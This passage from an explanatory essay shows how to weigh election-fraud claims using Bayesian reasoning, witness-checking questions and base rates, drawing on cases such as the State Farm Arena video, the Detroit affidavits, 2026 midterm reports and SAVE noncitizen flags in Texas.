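A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Before the election, a voter thinks her candidate has a 95% chance of winning if the election is honest. She thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will rig the result, and a 90% chance that any rigging would favor the other side. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the side the rigging favors always wins.

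Her candidate then loses. If the election was honest, the chance of that was 5%, and if somebody rigged it, the chance was 90%. The defeat is therefore 18 times as likely under rigging:

posterior odds = 5/95 × 0.90/0.05 = 90/95

Her estimate has risen from 5% to about 49% before she has seen any reports of fraud. If her candidate had won, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.10/0.95, and her estimate would have fallen to about 0.6%. The calculation does not depend on what she wanted to happen.

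The next table changes one belief at a time.

| Chance of winning an honest election | Chance of rigging | Chance that rigging favors the other side | Rigging, after a defeat | Rigging, after a victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 90% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 5% | 90% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 1% | 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 34% | 3% |

Certainty of victory distorts the voter's conclusion most. A voter who thought the race was even would end at 9%, while one who was 99% sure of winning would end at 83%. Believing that only the other side cheats matters less, since a voter who thought both sides equally likely to cheat would still reach 34%.

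Believing that rigging is rare can also protect her from suspecting fraud. If she had put the chance of outcome-changing fraud at 1 in 10,000, the same defeat would have raised it only to about 0.2%. But people can more easily check their expectations about who will win, because there are polls. Biden led the national polls before the 2020 election, so a Trump supporter who was 95% sure of victory started from a mistake, even if he reasoned sensibly afterward.

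The defeat also changes what voters conclude from later reports. Suppose the observer's story from the counting center is twice as likely if somebody rigged the election as if nobody did. A voter who thought there was a 49% chance of rigging would move to about 66%, and one who thought there was a 0.6% chance would move to about 1.2%. Both give the report the same weight, yet the first now thinks the election was probably stolen and the second still thinks the idea is absurd.

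### Wanting to win and expecting to win

The main rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want by accepting welcome evidence and finding fault with the rest. *When election expectations fail* draws on a related idea, cognitive dissonance, which is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. The paper tracked opinion during the 2020 election and found that perceptions of legitimacy polarized further as evidence of the outcome accumulated. This finding is weak evidence against the model of Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, because that model also predicts it.

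Similarly, *Examining false beliefs about voter fraud* reported on a survey taken three days after Biden was declared the winner, in which politically knowledgeable Trump voters were especially likely to believe in widespread fraud. Knowledgeable people may be better at defending what they want to believe. They may also have heard more of their party leaders' claims.

People's wishes may have shaped their beliefs before the survey began. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues randomized the outcome that people saw, but not their prior beliefs. Someone who badly wants a candidate to win may for that reason be sure that he will and that his opponents cheat. The study's result is good evidence that people's response to the outcome doesn't require any further influence from desire, but it can't show how they formed their expectations.

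A cleaner test would randomize expectations. Researchers could show half of a candidate's supporters accurate polls in which he is behind, then tell both halves that he lost. If suspicion comes from expecting a win, the supporters who saw the polls should be less suspicious. If it comes from wanting a win, the polls should make little difference, as long as both groups want it equally.

Real elections allow a rougher version of the test, because some people are surprised by a result they wanted. *Suspicious Minds* used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that interviewed people before and after the 2020 election. Losing voters who had not expected to lose lowered their rating of the election's integrity by about 0.52 points compared with losing voters who had expected to. Voters on the winning side who had not predicted Biden's victory also lowered their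 rating, by 0.28 points.

Wishful thinking can't easily explain why people who got the result they wanted would trust it less, but the simplified model can. If a voter gave her side a 5% chance of winning an honest election and a 10% chance of being the one that rigging would favor, a win should double her odds that the election was rigged. Wishful thinking may still contribute to the larger drop in trust among surprised losers, though that drop could also come from a belief that the other side is the one that cheats.

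Lavigne and colleagues found that their fact-check improved people's ability to tell true from false claims about equally at every level of approval of Trump. If people strongly resisted unwelcome evidence, the fact-check should have failed with those who most wanted the false claims to be true. Suspicion after a defeat therefore probably comes more from people's expectations than from a refusal to face evidence, although their wishes may well shape those expectations.

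### Ways to read a report more fairly

The simplest precaution is to write down, before the result is known, how likely each side is to win and what evidence would count against fraud. A supporter might write that the race is close to even and that a hand count matching the machine count would change her mind if she suspected fraud. This makes it harder to invent new standards after a defeat. The evidence for this precaution is indirect. Some of the people Kuhn studied couldn't say what would contradict their theories, and others thought of alternatives only when asked.

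Deliberately considering the opposite has better evidence behind it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 people in all, one of which again tested biased reading of evidence on social issues. Asking some participants to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced bias more than telling others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Telling people to be fair probably does little because most already think they are being fair.

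Readers can ask the same question about the report from the counting center. A supporter of the loser can ask whether she would believe it if the observer came from the other party and the worker had been counting in a county her own candidate won. A supporter of the winner can ask whether he would accept the explanation that the worker was copying a torn ballot if his candidate had lost. If the answer changes with the party, the reader's party preference is affecting how they judge the report.

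*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of message on about 3,760 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterms. One described Republican judges and officials rejecting Trump's claims of fraud, on the theory that people are more believable when they speak against their party's interest. The other, a prebunking message, warned people that they might encounter false claims and explained the safeguards that protect elections. A third group read an unrelated text. The table shows the share of each group who said that Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020.

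| Participants | Unrelated text | Republican officials | Safeguards explained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |

The overall gains were small partly because 61% of participants had already given the most favorable possible answer. Among Republicans, the message from officials of their own party added 11 points, a lot for a short text, but most still didn't accept Biden's victory.

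The effects were harder to detect in December 2022 and January 2023, when the message about Republican officials no longer measurably changed most outcomes. The explanation of safeguards still reduced belief in 2020 fraud in December. In a parallel experiment in Brazil after its 2022 presidential election, explaining the safeguards also worked more consistently than quoting allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro.

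Explaining election safeguards fits the belief-systems account well. It lowers a person's estimate of how likely fraud is, which limits how far a surprising defeat can push her toward believing that fraud occurred. Telling her that her candidate simply lost does not change that estimate.

The warning about false claims may be unnecessary. In another American experiment in January 2023, Carey and colleagues gave some people the explanation of safeguards with the warning and others the explanation alone. Only the version without the warning significantly raised confidence and lowered belief in fraud, although the warning helped people tell true statements from false ones. The research team suggested in the Lucy Institute's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people warned that someone might mislead them can become more skeptical of the message itself.

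Reaching people who already suspect fraud may be harder than persuading them. Around the 2020 election, about 64% of the Trump supporters in Lavigne and colleagues' browsing records opened no articles that challenged fraud claims with facts and evidence.

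## Checking what a witness or a video shows

After allowing for their own expectations, readers still have to work out what a particular report shows. They can settle many reports without estimating a probability by asking six questions in this order.

1. What did the witness observe, and what did she infer from it?
2. Did she observe it herself, or did somebody tell her about it?
3. When and where did it happen?
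4. What would normal procedure look like to someone who didn't know it?
5. Which record would settle the matter?
6. Who has examined that record, and what did they find?

Witnesses often mix observation with inference without noticing. Clint Curtis, the elections chief of Shasta County, California, said after losing his own race in 2026 that some ballots had looked, felt and smelled wrong. He claimed that mail-in votes could be counterfeit, and Sabalow (2026), in *FBI visits California MAGA county after vague voter fraud claims*, reported that FBI agents then visited. Other people can confirm or deny the smell, but a new batch of paper or a damp storeroom could also explain it. Curtis's job gives his observation more weight than a passer-by's, but his claim about counterfeiting is still an inference. A reader can rewrite a report using only what the witness saw, heard, touched or smelled,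 and then ask whether it still sounds like fraud.

An eyewitness can say how far away she stood and what happened next, which someone repeating her story usually can't. Retelling also tends to remove the details needed to check it. If a post begins with "my cousin works at the polls," the cousin is the witness, and the post is mainly a reason to find her and ask what she saw.

Checking when and where a video was filmed catches most recycled footage. After the 2020 election, people shared Russian footage of ballot-box stuffing as if it showed an American polling place. Staged footage usually contains mistakes in its props. In October 2024, a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up mail ballots marked for Trump. The county's election board quickly said that the envelopes were not the ones it used, and US intelligence agencies attributed the video to Russian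 operatives. A viewer can look for the earliest copy of a clip and compare the ballots, envelopes and machines in it with the county's published samples. These checks don't catch a genuine clip that somebody has cut short, which requires watching the rest of the recording.

Lawful election procedures can look suspicious. Before the 2026 midterms, people online warned that officials would disqualify any ballot a poll worker had written on. In many North Carolina counties, workers write "P" for provisional or "A" for absentee in a corner of the ballot so they can identify it if someone feeds it into a tabulator by mistake. Illinois workers initial ballots before issuing them, according to AP's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026).

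A record can settle a report only if it would look different under fraud than under the innocent explanation. Paper ballots would show that a machine miscounted them, but not that someone voted in a neighbor's name. The poll book and the signature are the records to check for that.

The last question matters because "there is no evidence" can mean that somebody looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Some reports remain unresolved even after people look. On Election Day 2026, voters in Fulton County, Georgia, reported false text messages about polling place changes. The county said it had not sent them, and election watchdogs did not know who had or whether the sender meant to deceive anyone, according to AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026). A fair note on that report would list the texts as confirmed and the sender as unknown.

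### Four reports from the 2026 midterms

A woman who said she had voted at a Manhattan community college posted a TikTok video accusing officials of giving her a ballot that was "missing half the candidates." She was right that one side of a page listed no Republican or Conservative Party candidates, but wrong to infer that officials had left them off. AP checked the sample ballot for that polling place, which had two double-sided pages. The side in question held four judicial races, and neither party had nominated anyone in any of them. Anyone could have looked up the same sample ballot. Party nominees also have good reason to protest if officials leave their names off.

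In Ventura County, California, a man showed that a hole in the ballot return envelope could reveal a vote for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor, if the voter inserted the ballot a certain way. A popular post called this proof that California was rigging elections. The man was right about what the hole could reveal, but county officials explained that each envelope has two holes, one on each side of the signature line, to guide voters with impaired vision. One hole goes all the way through so that workers can confirm that an envelope is empty and thread zip ties through a stack for storage.

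The ballot had three double-sided cards. Even without folding, a voter could put any of the six sides at the front, either way up, so the man had shown one of at least twelve arrangements. A hole that sometimes reveals a vote is still a small flaw in ballot secrecy, and the state advised worried voters to insert the ballot another way.

Stella Parton was one of many voters who complained about touchscreens in 2026. Voters in several states reported that the machines had chosen a Republican when they touched a Democrat's name. Some of them probably did see the wrong name light up, and people online inferred that someone had programmed the machines to switch votes. Similar reports surfaced in previous election years, according to ABC News' *Why reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (2026). AP reported that election officials again attributed almost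 all the complaints to user error or a badly calibrated screen. The counties with most of the reports used a device that typically prints a paper record for the voter to read before the vote is counted. A voter who finds the wrong name on it can ask a poll worker for a replacement.

*Dispelling Unfounded Claims About Voting Machine Issues* (Constan, 2026) notes that nearly all American voters review a paper ballot before casting it. This check has a gap, because many of the machines that print ballots also print a barcode, which the scanner reads but the voter can't. A hand count of the printed names would expose a mismatch. Texas law already requires officials to count a portion of paper ballots by hand, according to *Local GOP lawsuit wants hand count of all Texas ballots* (DeGuzman, 2026). The Potter County Republicans who sued for a full hand count argued, without offering proof, that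 voting machines could be vulnerable.

The failure in Westchester County, New York, was by far the largest of the four. When polls opened on November 3, scanners in all but one of the county's municipalities would not accept paper ballots, according to Westfair Communications' *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’* (2026). Voters put their ballots into secured bags for officials to count later. Part of the county lies in a congressional district where Mike Lawler, a Republican, was defending his seat against Cait Conley, a Democrat. Republicans are more likely to vote on Election Day, and people posting online inferred from this that Democrats had broken the scanners.

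Lawler, who had the most to lose, said there were "no shenanigans." The location also makes sabotage less plausible. Gothamist's *Voting machine snafu may delay results in NY House race* (2026) reports that the Westchester part of the district had backed Kamala Harris by more than 25 points in 2024, while Lawler's base was in neighboring Rockland County. A Democrat who wanted to hurt Lawler would have had more reason to break Rockland's scanners. This isn't conclusive, because Election Day voters may lean Republican even in a Democratic area.

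Staff from both parties scanned 79,447 bagged ballots, 15,467 on Wednesday and 63,980 on Thursday, according to News 12's *Westchester County scans 79,447 emergency ballots as counting continues* (2026). Police guarded the building and candidates watched the count (Belales, *Vote counting continues in Westchester after widespread machine problems*, 2026). Lawler conceded on Wednesday, before the count was finished (CBS New York, *Rep. Mike Lawler calls Cait Conley to concede N.Y.-17 race*, 2026). By Saturday morning the county had results from every election district (Katz, *Westchester election results reported*, 2026).

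Scanning the bags showed that officials counted the ballots in them, but it can't show how many voters saw the confusion and went home, which is closer to what the posts alleged. The county board said that poll workers turned nobody away, but voters can also give up on their own. An outsider could compare Election Day turnout in the affected municipalities with turnout in the one where the scanners worked, and with earlier midterms. A single working municipality is a weak comparison, but better than none. The county also still had to explain the cause to voters. A week after the election, County Executive Ken Jenkins was going ahead with a bipartisan panel, according to Westfair Communications' *Jenkins plans to move ahead with panel reviewing what happened* (2026).

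### The State Farm Arena video

On December 3, 2020, allies of the Trump campaign showed Georgia state senators clips of security video from State Farm Arena in Atlanta, where Fulton County had counted absentee ballots on election night. Observers and reporters left at about 10:30 p.m. Later, a few workers pulled containers of ballots from under a table and began scanning them. The campaign's allies said the workers had sent the observers away and then counted ballots from hidden "suitcases." Trump later told Georgia's secretary of state that there were at least 18,000 of these ballots, all for Biden, which would have exceeded Trump's margin of defeat.

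The clips showed workers taking out containers and scanning ballots with no observers nearby. The accusation depended on where the ballots had come from and why the observers had left, which the clips did not show.

Investigators from the secretary of state's office watched the earlier footage. At about 10 p.m., workers who thought they were finishing for the night had packed uncounted ballots into the county's ordinary containers and put them under the table, with observers and reporters still in the room. Their supervisors then told them to keep working, because state officials had objected to the county stopping so early. Frances Watson, the office's chief investigator, said in a sworn statement that nobody had asked the observers to leave, and that they left when they saw another group of workers, who had finished opening envelopes, go home.

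Some versions of the story added that officials had used a burst pipe as an excuse to clear the room. A leak had delayed counting at about 6 a.m., some 16 hours before the observers left.

The video also showed a worker feeding the same stack of ballots through a scanner more than once. Operators do this after a jam, once they have discarded the failed scan. Georgia had already counted all 5 million presidential votes by hand in November, which changed Biden's lead by only about 500. If workers had counted thousands of Biden ballots several times, the hand count would have reduced his lead by thousands. The hand count would not have exposed forged paper ballots, because it would have included them too. The earlier footage is better evidence about forged ballots.

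A confession then appeared on an Instagram account in the name of Ruby Freeman, one of the workers. Investigators traced the account to somebody else, who admitted creating it. State investigators, with help from the FBI and the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, found the allegations false, and Georgia's State Election Board closed the case in June 2023. In December 2023 a jury awarded Freeman and her daughter, Shaye Moss, $148 million in their defamation suit against Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer.

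### The Detroit affidavits

In *Costantino v. Detroit*, two voters asked a Wayne County judge in November 2020 to stop the county from certifying its election results. They submitted affidavits from a city employee and several challengers, whom Michigan law allows to observe the count and object. All of these witnesses had been at the TCF Center, where Detroit counted its absentee ballots. The city replied with a statement from Christopher Thomas, who had run Michigan's elections for 36 years and was advising the city clerk.

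| What witnesses reported | What they suspected | The city's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors told workers on November 4 to enter earlier dates for some ballots | Officials were accepting late ballots | The ballots had arrived on time, and workers were filling in a date that colleagues had left blank |
| Supervisors told workers not to compare signatures | Ineligible people were voting | The clerk's staff had already compared them in another building |
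| Ballots arrived before dawn in a vehicle with out-of-state plates | Somebody had brought in ballots from elsewhere | The city had rented a truck |
| Workers entered January 1, 1900 as a voter's birth date | The voters did not exist | The software demanded a date when workers added a name by hand, so they used a placeholder |

Judge Timothy Kenny refused to intervene. He found the plaintiffs' interpretation of events "incorrect and not credible," but he did not find that the witnesses had invented what they saw. One affidavit, he wrote, was "rife with speculation and guess-work about sinister motives." The challengers had missed a walk-through of the center on October 29, where they could have learned the procedures. The city employee also alleged that colleagues had coached voters to choose Biden, but she gave no names, dates or places, so nobody could check her claim.

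Melissa Carone, a contractor for the company that supplied the machines, swore that workers had repeatedly run the same ballots through the scanners. Judge Kenny noted that her account did not fit the other affidavits and that neither party's challengers had backed it up. Her claim can be checked against voting records, because every batch of 50 ballots that workers counted twice would leave 50 more votes than voters. The county's canvass found that many of Detroit's counting boards had slightly more or fewer ballots than recorded voters, but the discrepancies came to a few hundred out of roughly 250,000 votes.

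It is fair to object that Kenny's ruling was not conclusive, because he ruled on written statements, without cross-examination, and relied heavily on a man who was working for the city. A committee of Michigan's Republican-led Senate then spent months investigating and reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of widespread or systematic fraud.

### Asking how often the same thing happens without fraud

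A likelihood ratio compares how often an observation occurs with fraud and without it. The rate without fraud is usually easier to look up. In Ventura County, every envelope has the same holes whether or not anyone is cheating, so the ratio is 1.

One Detroit challenger swore that every ballot he saw after 4:30 a.m. was for Biden, who won about 94% of the city's vote. A challenger who watched 20 ordinary ballots would see only Biden votes 29% of the time (0.94 multiplied by itself 20 times). If forgers had filled in every ballot for Biden, he would see this 100% of the time, so what he saw would be about 3.4 times as likely with forged ballots as with ordinary ones (1/0.29). If he had watched 100 ballots in a row, the chance with ordinary ballots would have been about 0.2%, and the ratio nearly 500. Anyone taking such a statement should therefore ask how many ballots the witness saw.

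The numbers for the Atlanta video are rougher guesses. Suppose that smuggling would produce a scene like the one in the clip half the time, and that 1 in 5 honest counting centers would produce one when they stop and restart. The clip's ratio is then 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Earlier footage shows workers packing the ballots in front of observers. If that scene had a 2% chance under smuggling and a 95% chance otherwise, its ratio is about 0.02. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.05, so someone who has watched the whole video should lower their odds of smuggling by a factor of about 20.

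A clip is weaker evidence if someone found it by searching, as with James Blalock's name. If 1 in every 200 hours of footage showing honest election work contains a scene that looks equally suspicious, a team that searched 1,000 hours of it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

### Counting independent reports

Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if each could have turned out differently from the others. Suppose a certain kind of report is twice as likely under fraud as under an innocent cause, and the chance of fraud before any report is 1 in 1,000.

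| Reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of fraud afterward |
|---|---|---|
| One witness | 2 | 0.2% |
| Ten posts of one clip | 2 | 0.2% |
| Ten witnesses who had heard one another's stories | 4.7 | 0.5% |
| Ten independent witnesses | 1,024 | 51% |

Ten independent witnesses, each doubling the odds, together multiply them by 1,024. For the witnesses who had talked to one another, the table assumes that the first doubles the odds and each of the other nine adds only a tenth, because people who have heard a story are more likely to notice things that fit it.

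Reports from separate witnesses can all have the same innocent cause. Thousands of Westchester voters saw a scanner refuse a ballot, so the scanners certainly failed. But their accounts are almost no help in judging whether someone caused the failure deliberately, because the voters would have seen the same thing either way. Likewise, several challengers in Detroit could have seen birth dates in 1900, and a single software requirement would explain them all.

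A lack of reports from other witnesses can also be evidence. Suppose that ten challengers stood near the Detroit scanners, and that each independently had an even chance of noticing and reporting the constant rescanning that Carone described. If it happened, the probability that none of them would have reported it is 1 in 1,024. So before counting the people who support a report, it helps to ask how many others could have seen the same thing.

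To check whether reports are independent, a reader can compare the times, places and wording. Ten accounts that name different precincts and workers are probably separate. If all ten use the same unusual phrase, they probably have one source.

### When officials explain problems away

Many people who suspect fraud complain that officials have an explanation for everything, and Westchester's officials gave them some grounds by changing their explanation for ballot problems. According to Feuerherd's *Ballot problems in Westchester* (2026), the county's Board of Elections first blamed ballot paper that was too thick, then removed that explanation from its next statement. WXYZ's *Problem with paper ballots causes delays in New York's Westchester County* (2026) attributed the problems to a barcode on the ballots. The state board said that most of the scanners had not received a needed programming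 update. Bannister's *NY’s Westchester County Removes, Then Changes, Reason for Ballot Box Failure* (2026), published on a conservative media-criticism site, focused on the changes in explanation.

Shifting explanations are weak evidence of fraud, because honest officials who have to answer reporters within an hour often guess wrong. The explanations may not conflict, since a scanner without the right update might be unable to read a ballot's code. But shifting explanations are good evidence that an official's first account deserves little weight. Readers who repeated the thick-paper explanation that morning to rebut fraud claims were also repeating something nobody had checked.

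Officials also have reasons to play down their own mistakes, and a finding of "no fraud" can hide those mistakes. Carter Jones, whom Georgia's State Election Board sent to monitor Fulton County's count, reported no dishonesty but a great deal of sloppiness and poor management. Fact-checks that rely on officials' word can have a similar weakness. AP, for example, relied on election officials when it said touchscreen complaints were no more common in 2026 than before. A reader could check this by asking a county for its complaint logs from 2026 and an earlier year.

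Outsiders can check some explanations themselves. A Ventura voter can find the second hole in her own envelope, and an envelope from an earlier election would test the county's statement that it reuses envelopes where possible. Other explanations require access that only officials, parties or courts have. For the Westchester scanners, someone would have to examine the software on the machines and the records of who installed the update and where. Voters will have to judge the panel by whether experts from both parties saw those records and whether it publishes what they found.

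Some explanations can't be checked afterward. When voters in Bexar County, Texas, complained that machines had changed their selections, officials urged people to double-check their ballots (Short, 2026, *Bexar County responds to complaints of voting machines changing selections*). No record exists of exactly where a voter's finger landed, so "user error" is a reasonable guess about most such complaints but can't be confirmed for any one of them. A voter who sees the wrong name should call a poll worker over before leaving the machine and make the same choice again while the worker watches, because a badly calibrated screen will probably repeat the mistake.

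## Sorting flagged names with base rates

Some of the best-known claims of fraud begin with a list of names rather than a witness or video of a single incident. Someone compares a voter roll with other records, such as death notices or a citizenship database, and announces how many names matched. To judge the announcement, a reader needs to know what share of the flagged people are ineligible. As with a single report, the answer depends on the base rate as well as the strength of the evidence.

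### Why people overlook the base rate

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told participants that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 professionals. Some participants learned that 70 were engineers and 30 were lawyers, and others learned the reverse. Everyone then read five descriptions and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer.

The two groups gave almost the same answers, averaging 55% where engineers were the majority and 50% where they were the minority. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the two groups should have differed by a factor of about 5.4. If 50% was right where engineers were the minority, the other group should have said about 84%. Participants given no description used the proportions correctly, answering 70% or 30%. But when a description contained nothing useful, both groups ignored the proportions and said 50%.

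Bar-Hillel (1980), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, studied a problem about a hit-and-run accident. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a witness says that the cab was green. Tests show that she identifies either color correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, she would call 12 of the 15 green ones and 17 of the 85 blue ones green, so when she says green she is right 12 times out of 29, or 41%. The most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. Bar-Hillel argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore whatever ranks low. The witness's statement is about this cab, while the 85% is about cabs in general. People probably treat a flag on a voter's name the same way, because the flag seems more relevant to that voter than the base rate does.

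People solve base-rate problems better with natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts from one population, such as "12 of the 15 green cabs." Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students 15 such problems, and the share of correct answers rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of these experiments and estimated a smaller gain, from about 4% to about 24%, so most people still get the answer wrong even with counts.

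Psychologists disagree about how general base rate neglect is. Koehler (1996) argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* that people rarely ignore base rates completely and that the weight they give them varies with the task. Participants gave the proportions of engineers and lawyers more weight when Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) let them draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, perhaps because they could see that the draw was random.

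Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generality and Cognitive Basis of Base-Rate Neglect*, pointed out that almost all the evidence for this neglect came from problems with a very low base rate and a very accurate test. They tried a much wider range of problems and still found neglect, but participants fell into two groups, one that almost entirely ignored the base rate and one that almost entirely took it into account. Experience may not help people who ignore it. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people repeated feedback on a problem like the one about the cabs, and many kept making the same mistake.

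This dispute matters less for voter rolls than it might seem, because checking them combines a very low base rate with a very accurate test. Researchers have most often found the error under these conditions.

### A check that is wrong once in a thousand

Suppose a state checks a roll of 1,000,000 names, of which 100 belong to ineligible people. The check catches 90% of the ineligible people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

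| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Eligible | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are right (90 of 1,090). The other 1,000 are false positives, lawful voters whom the check wrongly flagged. An official who announced that the state had found 1,090 ineligible voters would overstate the number actually found by a factor of twelve, even though the check correctly clears 99.9% of eligible voters.

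The likelihood ratio of a flag here is 900 (0.9/0.001), far higher than that of most witness statements. But the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000, so the posterior odds are only about 9 to 100. If the roll had 1,000 ineligible people instead of 100, about 47% of the flags would be right, and if it had 10, fewer than 1% would be.

Another check can make the list much more accurate. Suppose officials look up the 1,090 flagged people in driver's license records, and this clears 95% of the eligible people and none of the ineligible ones. That leaves 50 false flags and 90 true ones, so 64% of the remaining flags are correct. The gain is smaller if the two sources share mistakes, as when neither agency recorded someone's naturalization.

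### What happened to 2,724 names in Texas

In 2025 Texas ran its roll of about 18 million voters through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security tool. Agencies had mostly used it to check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits until the Trump administration expanded it to cover voters. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reported that SAVE flagged 2,724 people as possible noncitizens, about 0.015% of the roll. One of them, Nel, had a passport and had been voting for almost ten years.

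The Texas secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without first comparing them with the records of the Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licenses, according to The Fulcrum. The counties then wrote to the voters. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas identifies thousands of potential noncitizens registered to vote* says the county removes anyone who doesn't prove citizenship within 30 days. If the state decides that someone who has voted is a noncitizen, it refers them to the attorney general.

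In July 2026, the secretary of state told counties to immediately reinstate any removed voters who had already shown the Department of Public Safety proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*). By September, the state had confirmed that 578 of the flagged people were citizens and had referred 117 others for investigation (Contreras, 2026, *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*).

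| Outcome by September 2026 | People | Share of the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as citizens | 578 | 21% |
| Referred for investigation | 117 | 4% |
| Neither | 2,029 | 74% |

If every referral holds up, between 4% and 79% of the flags were correct, and nobody can narrow that range without knowing more about the 2,029 people in the last row. They could include noncitizens who registered but never voted, because the state refers only people who voted, as well as citizens who ignored the county's letter or never received it. Declare said in *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) that it would lower the Texas figure in its tracker from 2,724 to 117, but this replaces a count of suspect registrations with a count of suspect voters.

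A referral means officials think a noncitizen may have voted and the case deserves an investigation. It doesn't prove that the person was a noncitizen on the day of the vote, that the recorded vote is hers, or that she knew she was ineligible. When Texas referred an earlier group of 33 people, the Texas Secretary of State's *Secretary Nelson Refers Potential Noncitizen Voting Cases for Investigation* (2025) called them "potential noncitizens." Many investigations end without an arrest. Nationally, about 1,600 federal cases had led to 160 arrests by September 2026, according to ABC News' *Administration's focus on noncitizen voting has led to 160 arrests* (2026). The true number could also be higher than 117, since SAVE can miss a noncitizen whose federal records are wrong or who registered with somebody else's details.

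SAVE is much more accurate on citizens than the imaginary check above. Even if all 2,724 flags had been wrong, it would have wrongly flagged only about 1 Texas voter in 6,600. A supporter of SAVE quoted by The Washington Times (2026) compared it with E-Verify, which employers use to check new hires and which wrongly flags fewer than 2 applicants in 1,000. At a rate of 2 in 1,000, Texas would have had 36,000 wrong flags. Both sides of the argument over SAVE have a point, because it classifies nearly every citizen correctly, yet at least a fifth of the people it flagged in Texas were citizens. The share is that large because noncitizens on the roll are so rare.

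Other places have had similar results. Stella reports in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, calculated that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that at least 22% of those flagged were citizens. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half of the flagged voters were citizens. According to The Texas Tribune, one of them had registered at his naturalization ceremony with help from a county employee, whose initials were on his registration form.

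These errors matter more as the number of checks grows. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by May 2026 states had put at least 67 million registrations through the program, and that some suspended flagged voters immediately. A federal judge blocked the use of SAVE, and the Supreme Court lifted the block in time for the midterms. Declare notes that states could check only individual voters until after the election, because federal law forbids them to upload whole rolls so close to Election Day. Individual checks should also produce a larger share of correct flags, provided the official already has some reason to doubt the voter.

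### Why asking for a voting record makes the list worse

Maricopa County, Arizona, finished its investigation, so its results are easier to interpret. According to Declare, SAVE flagged 137 registered voters there, 60 of whom had a voting record. The county attorney investigated those 60 and announced in September 2026 that 52 were citizens and 8 were noncitizens who had voted at least once in the past 16 years. So 87% of the flags on people with voting records were wrong. Three of the eight voted in the 2020 presidential election, out of about 2.1 million voters in the county.

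A flagged person who has voted is usually less likely to be a noncitizen than one who hasn't. Citizens on the roll often vote, while noncitizens on it have good reasons not to and may have registered by mistake. Limiting the list to people with a voting record therefore removes most of the noncitizens and keeps most of the wrongly flagged citizens.

Suppose 100 people are flagged as noncitizens, and 70 of them are noncitizens, of whom 2% have ever voted, while 30 are citizens, of whom 80% have. On average, 1.4 of the noncitizens and 24 of the citizens would have voting records. So although 70% of the flagged people are noncitizens, only about 5.5% of those with voting records are.

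Many lists have shrunk when officials checked them. OPB (2025) reported that 1,930 voters in Texas were flagged as "potential noncitizen" voters in the summer of 2024, and that slightly more than 100 people were under investigation a year later. Alabama moved to take more than 3,000 supposed noncitizens off its rolls in August 2024, but a judge stopped the program after thousands of them turned out to be citizens. In July 2026, DHS said it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most had applied to register but were still "pending," so they were not on the roll, according to *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026).

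DHS also announced that month that it had found 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It hadn't disclosed its method by late August, according to OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). The four states have roughly 40 million registered voters, so DHS flagged about 1 in 160, around 40 times the rate at which SAVE flagged Texans. A looser way of matching names is a likelier explanation for the gap than noncitizens being that much more common on those rolls. A method that wrongly flagged 6 in every 1,000 voters would produce nearly all of the 250,000.

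### How often two voters share a name and a birthday

Public voter files usually leave out Social Security numbers, so people who search them for double voters match names and birthdates. These searches compare every voter with every other voter, and with so many pairs, some matches are likely to be different people who share a name and birthdate. A match still looks convincing because few people have met someone who shares both with them.

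Suppose 1,000 voters share a name, and each is equally likely to have been born on any day in a span of 60 years. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and there are about 21,915 possible birthdates:

499,500 / 21,915 ≈ 23

Among 1,000 voters with the same name, about 23 pairs will share a birthdate by chance, even if nobody has voted twice. Doubling the number of people with the name roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to about 91. Chance matches are also more common when a name was popular for only a short time. If all 1,000 voters were born within 20 years, there would be about 68. One therefore can't assume that all, or even most, matches are double votes.

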